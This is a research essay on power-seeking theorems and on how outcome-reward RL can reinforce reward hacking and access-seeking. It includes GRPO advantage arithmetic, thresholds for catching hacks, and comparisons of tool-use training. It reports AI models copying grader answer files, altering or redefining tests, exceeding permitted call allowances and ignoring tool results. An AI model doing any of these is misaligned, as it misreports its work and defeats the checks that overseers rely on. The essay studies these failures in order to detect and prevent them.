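For language models, the hardest assumption to accept is that training picks at random among compatible goals. Reinforcement learning starts from a model with habits from earlier training, which presumably make some of these goals far likelier than others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues informally that training would favour goals that motivate power-seeking. A policy with such a goal would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. It would therefore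 earn high reward, and the updates would strengthen the goal that led to the good behaviour. This argument covers how such a goal could survive training, and the paper argues separately that one would arise.

### When power cannot rank the options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) generalises the idea to decision trees, which don't require a reward at every step. The agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes. Its utility function is drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and excludes no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

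Tarsney proves that if one option offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger option. If the larger option widens the range of what is on offer in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept some risk to get it. Money or computing power could have this effect if it helped with every possible goal, though Tarsney acknowledges that this idealises real resources.

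Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then power may give no ranking at all. His proof uses a pair of options that is easy to work out for four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to probability 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. The expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is pleased:

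| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent chooses to rule out an outcome and the second chooses to favour one. Without knowing which kind is more common, we can't say which option a random agent would probably take. So no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one the agent would probably choose.

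The theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For most goals, an agent does better by trying to gain such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would greatly harm them. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky.

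### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems do not support the conclusion people have drawn from them, that AI agents would disempower humanity. The fact that power would help with many goals does not imply that agents will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

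Thorstad objects in particular to the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open, but only conjectured that they would gather resources at the expense of other agents. An agent could avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone. He also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

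Tarsney's result on all-purpose resources fills part of this gap, but he leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the order at once.

Thorstad next argues that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. If developers replaced the shutdown state with a large enough network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around but never leave, most reward functions would favour entering it. At the fork, replacing A with ten end states turns the three-in-four majority for going right into a ten-in-thirteen majority for going left. If real agents behaved as the count suggests, developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If they did not, because the states in Dreamland are all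 much alike, the count would be a poor reason to expect them to avoid ordinary shutdown. The argument leaves the theorem intact, but anyone who applies it needs a reason for treating the states as separate outcomes.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one. But someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, however many crimes were possible. Krakovna and Kramar partly meet this objection by keeping only goals that fit the training data, but they still assume a random choice among those goals, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad disputes.

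He expects capable models trained on broad data to misunderstand their goals much less badly than simple game-playing agents do. To illustrate this, he asked OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chat reply does not show what a model would do after reinforcement learning in an environment.

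In a 2025 response to an earlier version of the critique, Tarsney defends only the claim that power is useful for most goals. He does not argue that real systems will have anything like random goals. *The Veto Variable* answers a related critique by Gallow. It derives the direction of the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals. It also concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size is not enough to make a prediction.

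### What carries over to a sandbox

The theorems can matter only where an early choice affects which states the agent can reach later. If we treat each response in an answer-only task as a single action, every response ends the episode, so none keeps more options open than another. If we treat each token as an action, continuing the response does keep options open, but only for writing more text.

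A sandbox has the structure that the theorems require. Deleting the repository closes off most of the final states the agent could have reached. Installing a package or obtaining a password usually adds new ones and leaves the old ones available. By Tarsney's definition, an agent gains power if it gets access to an extra directory without giving anything up and can do something new there. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to take such access. Like instrumental control incentives, the theorems apply to both instrumental competence and access-seeking.

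Developers choose rewards deliberately, however, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they usually try to specify a good one. If a developer rewards only end state A, every optimal agent goes left, even though putting the reward in any of the other three places would have sent it right. The choice of reward also matters in the DeepChem repair task. Submitting ends the episode and closes off every other option, much as shutdown does. But the length penalty reduces the reward for every action after the tenth, so by then an agent with a working fix does best to submit at once. Krakovna and Kramar's proof excludes such penalties because it assumes that no reward is negative.

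Once we know the reward, we can check directly whether access would raise it, as in the invented directory task, and we learn nothing more by counting other reward functions. Training on many tasks is somewhat closer to the setting of the theorems, because a model may work on many repositories with different tests, and a habit that helps in most of them earns reward repeatedly. Reading logs is one such habit, and looking for leaked solutions could become another if enough of the environments contain them. But the developer chose these rewards too, and most of them presumably favour working code. Whether training reinforces a habit therefore depends on whether it earns reward in those tasks, not on whether it would do so under most rearrangements of their rewards.

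An agent that can rewrite the checker in its sandbox has something like near-absolute power. It can produce almost any verdict with almost complete certainty, although it gains no comparable control over whether the code works. The prediction therefore applies to an agent whose goals depend on the verdict. The task's reward already gives that agent an incentive to control the checker, without any assumption about random goals.

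The theorems also leave out how training finds a policy. Krueger and colleagues showed with short-sighted learners that an algorithm can miss an incentive that is present. A trained policy also does not necessarily pursue reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes the network during training but does not ensure that the agent will keep optimising reward in new situations. A more direct way to look for what training strengthened is to compare checkpoints from different stages, as researchers have done with the open model OLMo-3.

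The result for trained agents in new situations is the most relevant to what a model carries over from its training sandbox, but it fits language models poorly. It doesn't cover behaviour during training, or in a deployment sandbox from which the agent can reach states it saw in training. A language model's exact state, including its full history of commands, is almost always new, but its response depends on how closely that state resembles earlier ones. The proof swaps the rewards of unseen states freely, regardless of any such resemblance.

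## What a single outcome reward can and cannot tell apart

An agent that is good at searching a file system can find a missing configuration file or a leaked answer key. Training that improves this skill makes the agent better at both. An outcome reward can distinguish the two uses only if they lead to different scores, which they often don't.

### The same command with and without permission

Each row below describes two invented rollouts with identical commands and identical results. Only the permissions differ.

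| Skill | What the model does | Permitted if | Not permitted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the file system | Lists every directory, finds a file of worked examples and reads it | The task offers the examples as reference material | The examples belong to the grader |
| Finding another route after an error | Fetches a package from a mirror when the usual server fails | The rules allow any public mirror | The rules allow only the usual server |
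| Installing a package | Installs a newer release of a library and reads how the code changed | The user wants the later fix carried back to the old version | The user wants a fix worked out from the bug report |

If the tests pass, all six rollouts earn the same reward.

Gui (2026) had to make such distinctions in *Coding or Cheating?*, which classifies the behaviour of nine coding models on 20 tasks. One task was to repair a build failure in the video software FFmpeg, and every model queried the packages installed on the machine. Gui treats this as ordinary engineering because the machine's setup is part of a build problem. On most other tasks, Gui counts the same queries as a search for a newer copy of the source code.

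A permitted step can also lead to a forbidden one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two. It first listed the task directory, as any careful agent might, and noticed a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader. It then copied the answers.

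### Eight attempts at one repair

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Two succeed, one alters the tests so that they pass, and five fail. The trainer does not restore the tests, so three attempts get a reward of 1 and five get 0.

GRPO turns these rewards into *advantages*, which determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each rollout. In the version that *MedLoc-R1* (2026) writes out, leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is

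$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}}$$

The mean reward $\bar r$ is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation in the denominator is about 0.484. Each success therefore gets $0.625/0.484\approx+1.29$, and each failure gets $-0.375/0.484\approx-0.77$. Some versions of the algorithm scale these numbers differently, but the attempt that altered the tests always gets the same number as an honest repair, because the formula uses only the rewards and all three successes received the same reward.

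Every token the model writes in a rollout usually gets the same advantage. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of open models, describes this approach, with corrections for errors such as malformed tool calls. In the example, the edit to the test file gets +1.29, and so does the harmless directory listing before it. In a failed attempt that diagnosed the bug correctly and then made a typing error, every token the model wrote gets −0.77, including the correct diagnosis.

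Honest work may appear to come out ahead, with two successes to one. But suppose the five failures were honest attempts too. Then the advantages of the honest attempts add up to

$$2(1.29)+5(-0.77)\approx-1.29$$

while altering the tests gets +1.29. If we think of the model as choosing between the two approaches at the start, this group pushes it towards altering the tests, because that approach succeeded every time.

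The result changes if the trainer detects the altered tests and sets that reward to zero before computing the advantages, as Xiaomi does with confirmed hacks. The mean falls to 0.25, the honest successes get +1.73 each, and every other attempt gets −0.58. The advantages now sum to +0.58 for honest work and −0.58 for altering the tests. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the trainer has added information that the tests did not provide.

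### How many hacks a developer has to catch

No trainer catches every hack. Suppose honest work succeeds 20% of the time and a hack passes the tests 90% of the time. The trainer catches a share $q$ of the hacks that pass, and a caught hack earns zero. Hacking then has the higher expected reward as long as

$$0.9\,(1-q)>0.2$$

which holds until $q$ reaches about 78%. In general the threshold is one minus the honest success rate divided by the hack's success rate. If honest work succeeds half the time, catching 44% of hacks is enough. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the trainer has to catch 94%.

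The threshold also depends on the size of the penalty. If a caught hack loses a point instead of earning zero, the threshold falls from 78% to about 39%. False alarms raise the threshold because they make honest work less rewarding. In the original example, wrongly rejecting a tenth of the honest successes raises it from 78% to 80%.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, made a similar calculation for a real training setup. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems. The model wrote a single program, which could redefine the `run_tests()` function that the grader called. They simulated an imperfect monitor by flipping a random 10% of the correct labels. A hack then had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that honest attempts succeeded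 roughly 35% of the time when hacking took off. The results of training with the simulated monitors were consistent with this comparison. In other runs, with light or infrequent penalties, the model still learned to hack.

An average success rate can hide the tasks where a model has the most to gain from hacking. Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. The average is 20%, but on the impossible half hacking earns more reward than honest work unless the trainer catches every case. A model that can recognise those tasks could learn to hack only there and work honestly on the others.

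Gui and Thaman both found more attempts to cheat on harder tasks. In Thaman's benchmark, the harder versions required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. Both studied already trained models, so their results show how difficulty affects what a model does but don't show what training reinforces.

### Hard tasks and rare discoveries

During training, difficulty also affects the size of each update. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, which as *RePO* (2025) notes tends to happen when tasks are too easy or too hard. Eight honest failures therefore teach the model nothing. If one of the eight is a successful hack, the update changes sharply:

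| Group of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task: 1 hack, 7 failures | 0.125 | +2.65 |
| Middling task: 2 honest successes, 1 hack, 5 failures | 0.375 | +1.29 |
| Easy task: 6 honest successes, 1 hack, 1 failure | 0.875 | +0.38 |

The same hack gets an advantage seven times as large on the hard task as on the easy one. The easy task has more honest successes, which raise the mean reward, so the hack's reward exceeds the mean by less.

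Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training on equally sized sets of problems. On the hard set, which the starting model solved 20% of the time, all the unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On the easy set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% did, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. However, the experiment used only one small model and ten runs per setting.

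The order of the problems may matter too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with similar loopholes. Hacking began sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did under many other orderings. The paper suggests this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few honest successes compete with a hack the model has already found. The two results are compatible if hacking depends on how hard the problems are once the hack is available.

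None of this happens until a hack turns up in some rollout. If a model hacks in one rollout out of 1,000, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of including a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Large training runs sample far more rollouts than this. Xiaomi's training run used about 25,000 per step, so a hack with a one-in-25,000 chance on every task would turn up about once a step. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier, which they attribute to the greater chance of sampling a hack.

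How often a model hacks before training is, on its own, a poor guide to how hacking develops during training. In some comparisons by Deng and colleagues, the model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the point where half its rollouts were hacks. In one of their environments, the model could see a few example tests. At first it often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass those tests and rarely wrote the expected answers directly into the code, but hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

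Developers want varied rollouts. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) explains that learning stalls when the attempts in a group are too alike, and that the standard remedy is to add randomness to the model's choice of tokens. More variety can help a model find an honest solution it would otherwise miss, but nothing in the method limits the variety to honest solutions.

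### Four ways to draw the line

To catch access-seeking without punishing competence, a developer needs a rule for telling them apart. The rule could depend on whether the task authorized the action, whether the action changed the solution or the checker, whether it had side effects, or whether the model needed it.

In a good test case, a model has to fix a bug in an old version of a library. It installs a newer release, reads how the maintainers fixed the bug, and copies the fix. Xiaomi's developers found this behavior in their own models' rollouts.

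| Case | Authorized? | Changes the checker? | Side effects | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a fix from a newer release | Depends on the rules | No | An extra package | Usually not |
| Writing correct code and also weakening the tests | No, if the rules protect the tests | Yes | Weaker tests | No |
| Querying installed packages to repair a build | Yes | No | None | Probably |
| Attacking an out-of-scope machine when the task has no permitted solution | No | Not necessarily | Possibly serious | Yes |

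**Authorization** comes closest to what access-seeking means, but it requires rules that cover the case. A rule allowing the model to install missing packages, like the one in the DeepChem task, doesn't clearly cover installing a newer copy of the project it is repairing. An ordinary user might welcome that shortcut, but a developer who wants to train debugging would not, since copying a fix takes little debugging. Xiaomi's training environments remove this ambiguity with explicit instructions not to retrieve existing solutions and network restrictions that block newer versions.

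Gui doesn't count a run as honest if the model obtains information from after the project's starting point, or information that contains the answer. There is an exception for the standard command `git log --all`, which programmers use routinely and which sometimes shows later commits. Gui counts using it as honest because showing later commits is not its main purpose. Gui also allows a model to reproduce a fix it remembers from earlier training, since it had that knowledge before the run began. Unlike remembering a fix, downloading one requires new access, but both can produce the same patch, so a developer who wants to train debugging gains equally little from either.

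A developer also has to decide whether to flag a model for finding information it could exploit, or only for using it. Thaman's automatic classifier flags any read of the grader's files. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, three were borderline because the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. Flagging only runs with evidence of use would avoid these errors, but it would miss a model that looked for an answer and found nothing useful.

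**It is easier to tell whether an action changes the solution or the checker**, because the trainer can compare the test files before and after the run. Looking for changes to the checker catches the altered tests in the group of eight and some cases that a check of the final code would miss. Deng and colleagues label a rollout as a hack if the program is correct but comes with a test function that would accept bad code. Thaman likewise scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both.

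The newer release passes this test because the model changes only the source code, and the patch may be good. A rule about the checker can therefore catch one form of reward hacking but miss access-seeking. It can also flag honest work, since some tasks require the model to fix a faulty test.

**Side effects** matter more outside a disposable sandbox. Some of Xiaomi's office-style tasks check for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases, which would be harmful in a real workplace. In the library case, such a check may find nothing, because the extra package disappears with the container, just as a legitimate dependency would. The exception is a machine where the new release replaces the copy that the tests load, in which case the tests may pass without any patch. Reading a confidential file can leave no trace in the final state, so a developer also needs a log of the actions.

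**Necessity** can mislead in both directions. The newer release is not strictly necessary if some attempts succeed without it, but neither are many good habits, such as running the tests a second time. The problem is more serious when the task has no permitted solution. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that it has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. The exercise has no solution within the permitted scope, so any action that solved it would be both necessary and forbidden.

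A task with no honest solution is also useful for measuring access-seeking. On a task that can be solved honestly, a high score may reflect competence, access-seeking or both. If there is no honest solution, a competent model that respects the limits should stop and report the problem. A model that goes out of scope instead is seeking access, provided the instructions make the scope clear.

### An action, a tendency and a value

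When a model cheats after training, people may conclude that the reward selected a particular action, that the model learned a general tendency, or that the model values access as an end in itself. Each conclusion claims more than the last and needs different evidence.

A researcher can test whether the reward selected an action by training otherwise identical models with and without the opportunity to earn reward through it. If the action becomes common only when it can earn reward, the reward is probably responsible. Wong and colleagues include such a control, in which they close the loophole and leave the rest of the training the same. A rise in the action's frequency is weaker evidence by itself, because every token in a successful rollout gets the same advantage, and a useless command can spread for a while just because it happened to appear in successful rollouts.

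To show that the model learned **a general tendency**, the researcher has to test it before and after training on tasks it did not train on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests models on unfamiliar programming problems before training, after fine-tuning on examples, and after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, cheating accounted for 14% of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, and 10% for two other models. The paper takes this as a sign of a broader tendency, but these were still programming problems with tests to beat, so the result does not establish that the tendency extends to other behavior, such as looking for passwords.

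In Gui's experiment, the sandbox had no network connection and no later commits, so searching for the published fix could not succeed. Nearly all the models searched anyway, which Gui interprets as a shortcut they learned in training environments that leaked answers. This may be right, but Gui did not compare the models with earlier versions, and the habit could have come from another part of their training. The models also had no advance evidence that the sandbox lacked the fix. A search that takes a few commands and might save a lot of work can be worthwhile even for a model with no habit of searching.

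The strongest claim is that a model **values access for itself**. Alex Turner, first author on the original power-seeking theorems, argues for it in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, written under his pen name, TurnTrout. He argues that developers will reinforce whatever completes tasks reliably, and that because many tasks involve seeking power, training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking actions. He concludes that there is a "decent chance" that the parts of the model this strengthens will prioritize gaining power for the AI's own sake. These premises could also be true of a model that seeks access only when a task calls for it. One commenter objected that the argument seems to imply that the network contains tiny agents with their own desires. According to the commenter, Turner replied that only the system as a whole would have the desire, and that its parts would not be agents.

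Counting how often a model seeks access cannot settle this, because rollouts don't record a model's reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) address the similar problem of whether a model is seeking reward by giving it contrasting beliefs and measuring the effect on its behaviour. A researcher could adapt this idea by training one copy of a model to believe that access improves its score and another to believe that it doesn't. If only the first copy sought access, that would suggest it wanted access as a means to the score.

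If both copies sought access, the second might just be repeating commands that had worked before. A stricter test would make access useless, penalize it, and make the familiar commands fail. In the two-step task with the directory of solutions, the researcher could empty the directory, tell the model it is empty, and deduct a tenth of a point for opening it. If a model still worked out an unfamiliar way in and accepted the penalty, across many different tasks, its behavior would be hard to explain by habit or by the pursuit of reward.

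## Experiments that train with and without tools

Several groups have trained the same model with and without a tool, such as an image cropper or a calculator. They mostly wanted better accuracy and were not looking for misbehaviour, but their results are relevant to whether rewarding only the final answer teaches a model to take useful intermediate steps.

### Cropping an image before answering

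Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two vision-language models on about 15,000 questions with checkable answers. The tool they studied crops and enlarges part of an image. Qwen3-VL-8B had been trained to use this tool before the experiment, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no explicit training with it.

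Each model went through three versions of the training. In the first, it had no tool. In the second, it had the tool, and a correct final answer earned 1 point whether or not the model had used it. The third added a bonus of 0.1 points for responses that called the tool and got the answer right.

They tested checkpoints on six benchmarks, once with the tool and once without, and sorted the questions on which the two results differed:

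| | The model calls the tool | The model has the tool but doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with it | Call gain | Schema gain |
| Right without the tool, wrong with it | Call harm | Schema harm |

The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt, which can affect an answer even if the model never makes a call. The tool's net effect on accuracy is the two gains minus the two harms. Each of the four is a product of three factors. For call gain, this is

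$$P(\text{fail})\cdot P(\text{call}\mid\text{fail})\cdot P(\text{correct}\mid\text{call, fail})$$

where "fail" means that the model gets the question wrong without the tool.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. On the other 40, it calls the tool 20 times and gets 5 right, a call gain of 5 points. On the 60 it could already answer, it calls the tool 30 times and gets 3 wrong, a call harm of 3 points. If the schema effects cancel, the tool adds 2 points. Training could double that to 4 by reducing the call harm from 3 points to 1, even if the call gain stayed the same.

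Something like this happened in the runs that had the tool and only the outcome reward:

| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Calls that fixed an answer, where the model fails without the tool | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
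| Calls that spoiled an answer, where it succeeds without the tool | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Most of the improvement shows up even when the model has no tool. Qwen2.5-VL learned to benefit somewhat from cropping, which at first lowered its score by 6 points and later raised it by 2. For Qwen3-VL, the benefit shrank from about 8 points to 5. In both models, tool calls became much less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

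The figures for corrected answers are hard to compare before and after training, because the questions a model still fails after training are harder than the ones it failed before. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions each model got wrong at the start. Tool calls on these questions succeeded far more often by the end of training, but not on the ones the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

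The three versions of the training compare as follows:

| Training | Accuracy without the tool | Qwen2.5-VL's calls when it has the tool | Qwen3-VL's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 64.4% (Qwen2.5-VL), 67.8% (Qwen3-VL) | Gain and harm both close to zero | Gain and harm both decline |
| Tool, outcome reward | 63.6%, 68.1% | Some gain remains, harm falls | Much the same |
| Tool, outcome reward and bonus | Not stated | More gain, but also more harm | Much the same |

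(The outcome-reward accuracies differ slightly between two of the paper's tables, and the paper gives the effects of the bonus only as curves.)

Both Qwen2.5-VL training runs used the same model, questions and answer scoring. The copy trained with the tool kept using it to fix answers, while the copy trained without it almost stopped calling it. This difference is good evidence that outcome reward can sustain an intermediate step in Qwen2.5-VL. For Qwen3-VL, earlier practice seems to have mattered more than which version of the training it received.

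Outcome reward did not make Qwen2.5-VL good at judging when to crop. On three of the benchmarks, the model got 370 questions wrong without the tool both before and after training, and still got them wrong with the tool after training. It made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. The bonus increased calls both on questions the model could already answer and on those it couldn't, so it did little to improve the model's judgement either.

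### A calculator for number puzzles

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Given 99, 11, 46 and 48 and a target of 44, one solution is (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, with calculator calls in one version and none in the other. They then applied RLOO, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The reward depended only on the final expression.

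On 1,024 new puzzles, the share of attempts that succeeded was:

| Training | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| RLOO, 100 steps | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| RLOO, 200 steps | – | 60.7% |
| DAPO, 100 steps | – | 66.0% |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Here it discarded 61% of groups. It also ran with twice the learning rate and a different limit on the size of updates, so the filtering may not account for all of its lead.

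During RLOO training with the calculator, the average number of working calls rose from below one per rollout to about one. The reward gave no credit for calls, so this is another case of outcome reward increasing tool use. But the model had already learned to make calls during fine-tuning, where many of the examples were correct solutions to which Xu and Wang had added a confirming calculator call. In the successful rollout they print, the model calculates that 88 / 2 = 44 before it opens the calculator, so the call only checks a result it already has. Training may have reinforced some of the extra calls simply because they appeared in successful rollouts.

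The calculator added 9.4 points before reinforcement learning and 6.0 points after the matched 100 steps. As in the vision study, most of what the models learned did not depend on the tool. In the calculator version, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%, so RLOO mainly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. The confidence intervals reflect variation between puzzles but not between training runs, so small differences between methods are hard to trust.

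Tool use can also disappear during training. When Xu and Wang tried ordinary GRPO with the calculator, both the reward and the number of calls collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can be unstable. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), by contrast, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with an existing method called ReTool, became more accurate on its training problems while increasingly answering without tools. Outcome reward therefore doesn't always favour tool use, since a model that uses tools poorly may earn more reward without them.

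### Calls the model makes and then ignores

A research agent looks things up before it answers, but if it already remembers the answer, it can ignore the search results and still earn full reward. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *tool-call hacking* and defines it as earning high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers when the model's reasoning doesn't causally depend on what the calls return.

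One study trained a version of DeepResearcher, an existing agent, with a larger set of tools that included web search, a browser for opening search results, and a knowledge graph. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for following the required format and for the answer. After training, 94.6% of the agent's tool calls were web searches and 3.2% used the browser.

The lopsided figures alone do not establish tool-call hacking, because search results come with short extracts that may be enough to answer many questions. In a second, more telling test, Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" and kept the formatting. DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found the information it needed. They say this was typical, but they give only one example and no rate, so we don't know how often the agent ignored genuine results.

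Their remedy adds rewards for using evidence. After each tool call, the agent must say whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. The trainer then replaces some of those passages with irrelevant text and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident that the result was helpful. A separate judge model scores whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources, the new agent scored 67.2% accuracy as graded by another model, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher with the larger tool set. When the researchers gave the agents an extra, useless tool on a set of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the new agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9.

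The swap test checks how the agent judges a passage, which is easier to measure than whether it used the passage to answer. An agent could learn to recognize off-topic passages and still answer from memory. The score for supported answers discourages this, but a remembered answer that happens to match the evidence would still count as supported.

Tool-call hacking is reward hacking in the sense used so far, provided the developer wants answers based on evidence. It isn't access-seeking, because the agent only uses tools it was given. A search whose results the agent ignores isn't much of an instrumental strategy either, since it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. It does earn the format score, so the reward isn't based purely on outcomes.

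### When extra calls cost nothing

The opposite problem is calling tools far more than necessary. In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built 2,215 training tasks with about nine tools each. The tools are small programs that run locally, and each question breaks down into sub-questions that a tool can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different rewards based on the number of tool calls, $p$, and the number of sub-questions solved, $q$.

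For a question with three sub-questions, the four rewards would score three possible rollouts like this:

| Reward | Solves one, in one call | Solves all three, in three calls | Solves all three, in nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, $q/p$ | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Completion, $q$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Product, $q^2/p$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Balanced, $2q/(p+1)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Under the precision reward, a model gains nothing by continuing after its first success, and the trained model left tasks unfinished. Under the completion reward, six wasted calls do not lower the reward, and the model overused its tools. The product reward made training unstable. The balanced reward worked best of the four. With it, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's calls that solved something rose from 27% to 48%, and the share of sub-questions it solved rose from 28% to 47%. Ye and colleagues compare the four rewards only in a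 chart.

The completion reward isn't strictly an outcome reward, since it gives credit for each sub-question. But a model maximising either reward has no reason to avoid a tool call that might help and can't lower the reward. A plain outcome reward discourages a call only when the call makes the final answer worse, as bad crops did in the vision study, or uses up turns that the model needs. A length penalty like the one in the DeepChem task slightly reduces the reward for every action, but the reduction is the same whether the action is permitted or forbidden.

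The model was allowed to use every tool in these tasks, so its extra calls were wasteful but broke no rules. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model would also have tried a tool that the instructions prohibited.

### The comparison that nobody seems to have run

Cropping leaves the original image intact, a calculator returns a number, and a search engine returns text. None of these tools gives the model a file it could alter to change its score or a permission it could take. The studies show that outcome reward can teach or strengthen tool use as a means to an answer, at least in some models, but they can't show whether a model trained in a stateful environment learns instrumental strategies beyond tool use.

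*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox in which models can write files, run programs and install software. Strong models used it resourcefully even without extra training. One model, asked to predict the properties of chemicals from their names, installed Java and a package that converts names into molecular structures. For training, the researchers took ordinary reading tasks and stored the background documents as files that the model had to find. Before this training, weaker models did worse with the sandbox than without it. After training with outcome reward alone, they did substantially better with it than without it, and they also improved when they had no sandbox. These findings are about capability, and the behaviour rewarded in training is instrumental competence.

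Testing a model trained in a sandbox without its tools doesn't show how it would have behaved if it had been trained only to give answers, because behavior learned with tools can carry over. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that learned to cheat in coding environments with tools also cheated on coding problems without them.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) measures access-seeking. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, is given tasks in which it may call an outside service up to a stated allowance. The tools let it exceed the allowance, and the extra calls produce real additional work, which earns more reward. Shen counts a violation as profitable only if it earns more than any rollout within the rules could. In one experiment, a quarter of the training tasks contained this conflict between the allowance and the reward. After 128 updates, 97.9% of the model's attempts at one of these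 tasks were profitable violations.

This is strong evidence that a reward for useful work can teach a model to exceed its permissions when doing so earns more reward. However, Shen designed the conflict tasks to reward violations, and the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary training tasks do the same. Shen mainly compares training with the task reward alone to training with a penalty for violations, both in stateful environments.

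A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, using checkers with the same flaw. One copy would only give answers, and the other would act in a stateful environment. The test would then measure access-seeking in both copies on new tasks. Searches of preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist on a forum or inside a company.

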